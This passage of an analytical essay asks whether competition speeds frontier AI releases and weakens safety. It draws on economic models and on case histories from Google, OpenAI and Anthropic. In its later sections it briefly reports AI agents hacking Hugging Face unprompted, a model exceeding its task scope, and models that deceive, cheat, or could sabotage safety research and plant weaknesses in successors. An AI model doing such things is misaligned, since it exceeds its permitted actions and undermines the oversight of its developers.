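*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to describing a merger, because it holds the industry's total resources fixed. Firms divide these resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total, the industry devotes more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Merging firms has the opposite effect.

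The key assumption is that speed and safety compete for the same resources. In Gan's main results, labs can't trade one for the other, because each devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety. When Gan raises that to 25 percent, racing labs respond by increasing the share they use for research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of disaster falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also controlled their pace.

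Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which they expect a loss but race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well compete and "hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where the threat of preemption makes firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss.

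In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe because firms spend some of them on safety. A well-funded merged project could therefore be safer than the separate projects it replaced and faster than a merged project with a tight budget.

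*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete for a prize by taking a risk that could destroy them all if it passes an unknown limit. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each one beyond the second makes the group less reckless. This is probably because a player in a crowded contest has little chance of winning but still loses everything in a disaster.

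Gan's version with a fixed danger per lab has a similar pattern. The incentive to compete is strongest with three labs and weakens slightly with four, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what all the labs stand to gain. The models therefore differ on whether ten labs are worse than three, but in all of them having even one rival makes a large difference.

### When two rivals restrain themselves

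The labs in Gan's model can't hold one another back. If one of three labs slows down to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent instead of to 6 percent. But each lab in the model chooses its research share once and keeps to it, while real companies can watch a rival and change course.

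In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The model is therefore about how far firms go, not how fast. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is still advancing. A firm stops when the percentage gain in its profit no longer makes up for the added risk of losing everything.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, two rivals go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. These two limits can be close. In one example where firms do research to cut their production costs, the monopolist stops after cutting its cost by 40 percent, and two rivals stop somewhere between 40 and 44 percent.

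That comparison understates the effect of having no rival, because this "monopolist" still competes with a firm that uses the original technology, and part of its gain comes from taking that firm's customers. In the example, a 10 percent cost cut carries about a 5 percent risk of disaster. The cut would raise the "monopolist's" profit by about 10 percent, but a true sole seller's by only about 5 percent. Under the same stopping rule, the sole seller would not advance at all.

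The limit on how far rivals go also disappears if firms take too long to notice each other's decisions. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival, unaware, carries on. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case both may keep going until a disaster occurs.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart AI development. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than firms can develop AI at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what is safe. The firms can therefore avoid all risk of disaster by "pacing", or developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances, as several AI executives called for in 2026.

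Whether they do so depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β (beta). Fudenberg and Koh reduce the rising danger of a race to a single equivalent rate of disaster, λ (lambda), and find three possibilities:

- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race. When both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both pace. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer the race, so they have nothing to agree on.
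- **λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** the firms may race or pace. Both would do better by pacing (except at the lower limit, where they are indifferent), but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** the firms can pace, and permanent racing is no longer stable. The danger is so great that a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

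For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, because pacing then reduces growth by less.

So two rivals can sometimes be as careful as a sole developer without any law requiring it. In the middle case, each firm holds back because if it sped up, the other would too. This requires each firm to be able to see what the other is doing.

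Hidden progress weakens this threat. Suppose each firm uses a new model internally before releasing it, and its rival learns of the model only on release. If g is 0.5 and this lag is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months' work at top speed before its rival can respond. In the middle case, when there is a limit on how dangerous AI can become, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models.

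In this part of the model, AI creates danger only once a firm releases it, so the results don't cover accidents during internal use. If unreleased AI were dangerous too, a longer lag would do more harm than the model shows, but a firm might also have less reason to race in secret.

### Where competition slows development or improves safety

Economic models of AI differ on whether competition speeds up development. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) examines how AI development affects energy use. Each developer chooses how capable to make its AI, and greater capability requires more computing power and electricity. In this model, competition can reduce the reward for extra capability, because developers share the market and their revenue grows more slowly as both improve. A dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand, much as a larger firm can spread the cost of research over more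 sales.

The model leaves out two factors that matter to Gan. Developers face no risk of disaster, so a monopolist has no special reason for caution, and they gain nothing by reaching a level of capability first. Even without these factors, competition restrains developers only in a moderately sized market; if the market is large enough, both choose frontier capability. In one of Gui and Dai's case studies, this happens once the market's potential exceeds $170.5 billion. They consider that plausible because US investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025, although that figure measures what companies spend rather than what customers will pay.

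*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can make companies spend more on safety. Tsoy considers one AI provider that supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. An agency pays for the mistake if the model gives a customer bad legal advice. An agency with a safer model has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. For five companies with moderately similar products, Tsoy's equations imply that reducing accident costs is worth more than twice as much to the company that does it as to the industry.

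Business stealing leads to too little caution in Gan's model and to extra caution in Tsoy's because the two models cover different accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies only smaller errors. If a travel agency's chatbot makes a mistake, for example, its rivals lose nothing and may gain customers. Gan models catastrophes, and if a frontier lab caused one, its rivals would have no customers left to gain.

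Even for ordinary errors, competition has mixed effects. Adding companies reduces what each one earns, which can lower their total safety effort. A sole provider may also spend too little on safety, because it bargains with its customers and captures only part of what a safer model is worth to them. A monopoly over frontier models could therefore take more care than competing firms to prevent catastrophes but less to prevent everyday mistakes.

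### If disaster is unlikely

Most of the monopolist's caution in Gan's scenario comes from a 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed, which many experts would consider far too high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers typically answered 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't assume that labs develop AI at full speed, so estimates that did would probably be higher.

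The table shows how the sole lab's pace changes as the risk falls. "Full speed" means spending half of all computing power on research. The values of a month come from Gan. The times for the three lower risks are approximate and are calculated from Gan's equations, assuming a head start counts for as much as before.

| Chance of disaster at full speed | Value of a month at full speed | Time taken by a sole lab | Time taken by three racing labs |
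|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 69 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 1.7% | about 48 months | 14.6 months |
| 10% | 0.63% | about 34 months | 14.6 months |
| 5% | 0.31% | about 22 months | 14.6 months |

At a 5 percent risk, the sole lab takes only about four months longer than the 18 months it would need at full speed. It would still be slower than three racing labs, but by about 7 months instead of the 51 in Gan's main scenario. At this risk, a month's delay from full speed cuts the hazard by 0.31 percent, barely more than the 0.25 percent lost by waiting. If the risk is below about 4 percent, the sole lab has no reason to go slower than full speed.

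An impatient monopolist would accept more risk before slowing down. If a sole lab discounted its future income by 12 percent a year instead of 3 percent, waiting a month would cost it 1 percent of that income's value, so it would slow down from full speed only if the risk was above about 15 percent. Revenue that grew quickly with each new model would have a similar effect.

When the risk is small, the forces in the older theory matter more. A secure monopolist may still delay a new product because it would replace profit the firm already earns, or hurry because the firm keeps the whole benefit of a better one. Gan's model can't show which incentive is stronger, since its labs earn nothing from customers along the way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivalry also isn't the main reason firms race when the danger is low. Both firms earn more by racing, so a common owner who kept the two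 firms level would also choose racing over pacing.

These models assume that developers care only about their own profits, so they understate how cautious an owner would be if it also cared about the people a catastrophe would kill. A government might therefore slow down because of a risk that a private monopolist would accept, although it would also have to consider what people lose by getting useful AI later. UChicago Harris reports that a public project designed to put safety first could lead private competitors to be more careful too. This benefit would come from the owner's goals, and the project would not need to be a monopoly.

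## How rivalry has affected AI release decisions

No company has ever been the only one able to build frontier AI models, so researchers can't study when a monopolist would release them. The evidence consists of cases where companies changed their plans after a rival acted. But a company may follow a rival's launch for reasons other than keeping customers. The launch may have revealed demand that the company had doubted, or withholding its own model may no longer prevent misuse because people can already get a similar one elsewhere.

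### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT was released. It described the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly turned down requests to release the chatbot, at least once because it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. The chatbot's two lead developers left Google in 2021 and started their own company.

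OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so it had to move more cautiously. Later in December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described plans for more than 20 new AI products, a faster review process and a decision to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the American and British public on March 21, 2023, which was 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch and 22 months after the LaMDA demonstration.

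Google seems to have lowered its standards to release Bard. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested the chatbot called it a "pathological liar", and that Google's head of AI governance overruled a team that had judged it not ready for release.

Google said it had waited to release a chatbot because of concerns about accuracy and its reputation, and those concerns were reasonable. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

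Cost is another possible reason. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that giving short AI answers to half of all searches would cost Google about $6 billion a year, which is less than 4 percent of its $162 billion in search revenue in 2022. Google could also reduce the cost by changing the product, and it launched Bard with a smaller version of LaMDA to save computing power.

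Arrow's argument would suggest that Google held back to avoid cannibalizing its search business. Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer results to advertise beside. Google didn't give this as a reason, but few companies would admit to it. Its later behavior is consistent with this explanation, since it put Bard on a separate website within months but didn't show AI answers to all American search users until May 2024. That behavior is also consistent with Google's official explanation, because a wrong answer in search does more damage to its reputation than one from a chatbot labeled as an experiment.

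Under both explanations, Google was cautious because of its existing profit. Its very profitable search business depended on trust, while a start-up with no search business has little to lose from a wrong answer.

The timing is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the change. Chatbots didn't become much more accurate or much cheaper in those 16 weeks, so accuracy and cost can explain why Google waited but not why it stopped waiting. It is harder to say whether Google feared losing users or had learned from ChatGPT's success that tens of millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up, which nobody had known before. Google had no power to block OpenAI's product, whereas AT&T could keep other makers' answering machines off its network, so its similar doubts about those machines went untested for years.

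### Google's study of worse search results

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, much like the ability to raise prices without losing customers.

If users stay when the product gets worse, they probably also stay when an improvement arrives late, so the company loses little by delaying. The finding therefore shows how secure Google's position was two years before ChatGPT, but not that Google took advantage of that position. In the same ruling, the court credited Google with consistent innovation and the best search engine, and the study was about the quality of an existing product rather than the release of a new one.

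### Releases that companies brought forward

OpenAI may have rushed ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives worried that a rival would launch a chatbot first, so they had staff build one from an older model in about two weeks.

A more direct statement came in January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", but didn't say which ones. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had announced that timing before R1 came out. There is better evidence that R1 affected what OpenAI released. R1 showed users its full reasoning, and Altman credited it when he promised that OpenAI's models would soon show more of theirs.

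After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports of the memo, OpenAI would postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants in order to improve ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and The Verge reported that it had brought the release forward. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. If OpenAI did release it early, it was probably by only a few weeks. The rivalry also delayed the other products, so a measure that counted only GPT-5.2 would overstate how much the rivalry sped OpenAI up.

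Rivalry may have shortened safety testing too. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had to fit its tests into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made testing faster. That could explain part of the reduction in testing time, but not why some outside testers felt they had too little time.

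The rival is easier to identify in the GPT-4o case than in the general decline in testing time, because Google had announced its conference date in advance. But the possible change in GPT-4o's release date was only a few days or weeks, and none of these cases shows that a company released a model many months earlier than it otherwise would have.

### What safety policies say about competitors

Most large developers have published policies on which safeguards a model needs before release. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and note that most of these efforts remain voluntary.

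Some of the policies make exceptions for what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to a danger another company was already creating. Google DeepMind's policy describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

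In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

These clauses are first-hand evidence that companies expect rivals to affect their standards, though they don't show how often that has happened. They also give a reason unrelated to sales, which is that one company's caution achieves less when another has already released something just as dangerous.

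### Models held back despite rivals

That reason also appears in the history of Anthropic's first model. The company trained it in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up the chance to be first. A rival's launch of ChatGPT then removed its reason for waiting. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to deploy the model now that the gap with the best public models was smaller.

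OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. OpenAI said it spent six of those months on safety work partly because it worried about setting off a race. It also asked forecasters how the launch would affect other developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In its report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. It was also the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (Landolt, Lorenz et al., *The Oracle's Gambit*, 2026).

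Anthropic gave organizations that maintain important software access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that there were about 150 of these organizations. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

On June 9, about two months after the public restriction began, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, stayed limited to a small group. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set its safeguards to err on the side of caution so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The earlier release therefore means that some questions, including harmless ones, are passed to a weaker model, though Anthropic doesn't mention rivals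 as a reason for hurrying.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that rivals don't force a company to sell a model to everyone as soon as it can. It is weaker evidence that rivalry has no effect, because Anthropic believed the model was well ahead in cybersecurity, and a company that is ahead loses less by waiting. Anthropic also still earned some revenue, since participants paid $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a few characters of text), two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. If the price was high because the model was expensive to run, Anthropic may not have been able to serve the general public in April anyway.

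OpenAI held back its Astra model for even less time. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Altman said keeping the best models to a few people was not a good strategy, but that OpenAI needed a little more time (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布*, a Chinese news report). OpenAI released the model about a month later, with limited access to its advanced hacking features. At the end of September, it decided not to release the next Astra model because that model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

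| Model | Held back from the public | Approximate length | Main reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 to March 2023 | 22 months | Accuracy and reputation |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | A year | Avoiding a race |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | 7 months | Safety testing |
| Anthropic's Mythos class | April to June 2026 | 2 months | Hacking ability |
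| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | 1 month | Hacking ability |

The delays got shorter as more companies reached the frontier, as one would expect if rivalry speeds up releases. But there are only five cases, and their starting dates aren't strictly comparable, because some count from the end of training and others from an announcement. Developers have also become quicker at building safeguards, which could also explain shorter delays. The government now affects the timing too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks led the Trump administration to step in twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

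The public also learns only about the models that companies choose to mention. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and said it would not release anything that capable for many months. A company can start using such a model internally well before releasing it.

### How rivals shorten the useful delay

Rivals can shorten a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview even if the developer cares only about safety. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which only selected defenders have access. It succeeds if a defender puts protection in place before attackers get a comparable model, for example from a competitor, and before the public release. The chance of success is:

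μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the restriction in years. Suppose defenders need five months on average, as in Commey's illustrative baseline. The results then depend on how soon attackers can find another model:

| Average time until attackers find a substitute | Chance of success with a 2-month restriction | Chance of success with a 1-year restriction |
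|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 32% | 70% |
| 3 months | 25% | 38% |

Extending the restriction from two months to a year adds 38 percentage points to the chance of success when rivals are far behind, but only 13 when they are close. In both cases, legitimate users lose another ten months of access. A careful developer might therefore choose a short restriction simply because other companies will soon release something similar. An outsider who saw only the dates could not tell whether the developer acted for this reason or out of fear of losing customers.

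### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, company leaders said they wanted to go slower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support within nine hours.

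Earlier that summer, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. The US government applied the same reasoning to countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury as responding that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

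These statements show what executives believe, or want others to believe, about rivalry, but they don't measure its effect. Blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work on Astra, about a week after the Axios article, shows that one company can slow down alone, at least for a month. No company has tried to do so for a year, so it is unclear whether one could.

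Amodei promised to take only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman made the same promise. This access doesn't slow either company down, but it would make racing in secret harder during a joint slowdown.

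On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint says that consumers are harmed when companies agree to move more slowly than they would under competition. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

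The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs and the companies disagree about whether a slower pace is good and whether the companies made an illegal agreement, but both assume that competition speeds up development. This shared assumption isn't independent evidence, since the complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies and their employees.

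Other critics think the proposals are about market position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power with Anthropic. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that Amodei's fears conveniently crush the competition. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies.

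The critics' suspicion and the executives' account can both be true. A company worried about its rivals has reason to welcome a rule that slows everyone, and more reason if the rule is harder on newcomers. How much the rule would protect incumbents depends on its details. A testing requirement for only the most capable models would have little effect on a small start-up until its own models reached that level, whereas a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would immediately remove a group of competitors.

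## Would a sole AI developer release more slowly?

The case for expecting a sole AI developer to release its models late has four premises:

1. No rival can take its customers while it waits.
2. A new model mainly replaces sales of its own older models.
3. Waiting lowers the risk that a release does harm.
4. The developer wants profit, so it waits whenever the harm it avoids would cost it more than the income it gives up.

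If all four are true, a sole developer loses less by waiting than a firm with rivals does, and so it waits longer.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has finished a model that would add $2 billion a year to its profit, after subtracting what it would lose on its older models. Waiting a month would cost it a twelfth of that, or about $170 million. Using that month for extra testing would save it an average of $400 million in lawsuits, refunds and lost trust. A sole developer would therefore wait.

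A competing firm gives up the same $0.17 billion. It also faces a 25 percent chance each month that a rival releases first and takes $2 billion in business, an average loss of $0.5 billion. A month's delay costs it $0.67 billion in all, so it releases the model without the extra testing.

| Yearly profit the model would add | Cost of a month's delay to a sole developer | Cost to a competing firm | Who waits for the testing? |
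|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.5 billion | Only the sole developer |
| $2 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.67 billion | Only the sole developer |
| $30 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | Neither |

In the last row, the model opens a new market, and both developers release it immediately. The competing firm would do so even if it expected to win only a third of that market, because a month's delay would still cost it $1.33 billion. In the first row, the competing firm immediately releases a model that adds nothing to its profit, only to keep its customers. The sole developer delays any model that would add less than $4.8 billion to its annual profit.

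A sole developer's delay may still be short. If a second month of testing would save $0.2 billion and a third only $0.1 billion, it releases the $2 billion model after two months.

### Could anyone take its customers?

An international facility that was the only place allowed to build frontier models would satisfy premise 1 for as long as its member states enforced the ban on building them elsewhere. Without such a law, a monopoly would be harder to secure. Forethought argues that the rising cost of training will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both break even. Revenue would probably have to be higher than that, because two sellers would push each other's prices down.

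A sole American developer would still have competitors abroad. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen, a Chinese family of such models. The count is weak evidence about sales, but it shows that many developers know how to work with an alternative.

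Even an unlikely entrant could lead a sole developer to release sooner, because the developer has more profit to protect than a competing firm does (the efficiency effect). Suppose the developer would lose $10 billion if an entrant released first. For the $2 billion model, a 2.4 percent chance of entry each month would make waiting cost more than the testing is worth.

This assumes that the first developer to release would keep its customers. It might, because a company that builds products on a model gradually learns that model's strengths and failures, and would have to learn another's if it switched. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* studies an incumbent that expects a later entrant and can encourage customers to gain this experience now, for example by charging them less. Such an incumbent has a reason to release early even while it has no competitors.

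A Chinese rival would hurry a single American project less if the project had a longer lead. Forethought explains that pooling all the American companies' computing power could lengthen the lead, which would let the project go slowly later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the merged project. And if the government had created it to beat China, politicians might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. Forethought's best guess is that merging would intensify the race with China. If so, premise 1 fails for the kind of sole developer that Washington is most likely to build.

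Rivals can also push each other to be careful. Forethought notes that they have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and, if customers can tell the difference, sell safer products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This isn't strong evidence, since Amodei runs Anthropic and is describing its good influence, but the mechanism is plausible. A sole developer wouldn't face this pressure, because recruits would have no other AI company to join.

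### Do new models replace old ones?

The best test of premise 2 comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to many companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025 and examines three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of other companies' models did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of any comparable model, including Google's own earlier one.

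So one launch out of three fits the premise. The other two are weak evidence against it, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew about fivefold over the same months, and the new traffic could have hidden some switching. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first. Some of its new users may have come from rivals' models outside OpenRouter, and a sole developer would already have those users as customers.

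Older models also evidently keep some of their sales after newer ones come out. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured demand for 16 families of open-weight models and found older and newer versions in use side by side. The data are a single snapshot, so they can't show how fast customers switch.

Premise 2 is least convincing for a model that can do work no earlier model could do. If customers start using AI for work they previously paid people to do, the developer's new income comes from money previously spent on wages, not from its older sales. The $30 billion market in the example is this kind of market. A sole developer would then have the same reason to hurry as any other firm, and perhaps a stronger one, since it would not have to share the market.

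### What subscriptions change

Subscribers on a fixed monthly fee pay the same after the model improves. Suppose 100 million people pay a sole developer $20 a month. A better model would attract 5 million more, adding $1.2 billion a year in revenue, but would cost an extra $1 a month per subscriber to run, or $1.26 billion a year across all 105 million. Releasing it would reduce the developer's annual profit by $60 million.

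A competing firm with the same costs might release it anyway. If waiting would drive a tenth of its subscribers to a rival, the firm would risk losing $2.4 billion a year in revenue. A sole developer's subscribers can leave only by giving up frontier AI. The sole developer also doesn't have to persuade existing customers to buy again, as a monopolist selling durable processors does.

Charging separately for the new model changes the result. If one subscriber in ten pays an extra $20 a month for it and nobody else has access, revenue rises by $2.4 billion a year and running costs by only $0.12 billion. Charging by the amount of use has a similar effect. thomaaaskirk writes in the newsletter post *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that Anthropic introduced a new way of charging for Fable because the model used so many tokens. A sole developer would have reason to delay if it sold only flat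 subscriptions, but much less if it could charge more for its best model.

### What waiting buys

Waiting is useful only if the developer can do something with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

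His argument is about slower development. Delaying only the release achieves less, because the developer's own staff usually work with a model before anyone else can. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds signs that companies used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, points out that some of the worst known accidents have involved unreleased models. In one of them, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to attack it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

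Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Nolan quotes its prospectus as saying that the company's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in its successors even if it had no customers.

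Premise 3 is therefore true of harms that involve customers, such as bad advice or help with hacking, but mostly false of harms inside the company. Even for harms that involve customers, delaying release for a long time may backfire, because people outside the company find faults that its own testers miss. Giving a limited group access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, partly avoids this problem.

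A profit-seeking developer also counts only the harm that it would have to pay for. If an accident causes more damage than the company can pay for, the company goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Even a sole developer, with a whole industry's profits at stake, would therefore undercount the damage.

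### Investors and computing bills

Real AI companies don't fit premise 4 exactly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors. These arrangements let Anthropic give up profit but don't specify how much.

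*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company would not slow down by itself and that its core plan is to have AI build better AI. A month later, Anthropic did take two steps alone, though neither directly delays a release. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

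Large bills could give even a sole developer a reason to release quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, so the company needs to grow quickly to afford them.

But a bill that the developer must pay whether or not it releases a model doesn't make a month's delay more expensive. In the example, the sole developer would still compare $0.17 billion with $0.4 billion. The bills matter if the developer might run out of money, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A monopoly should also find it easier than a competing firm to raise prices or borrow. It would be most at risk of running out if it had signed its contracts assuming that each new model would go on sale immediately.

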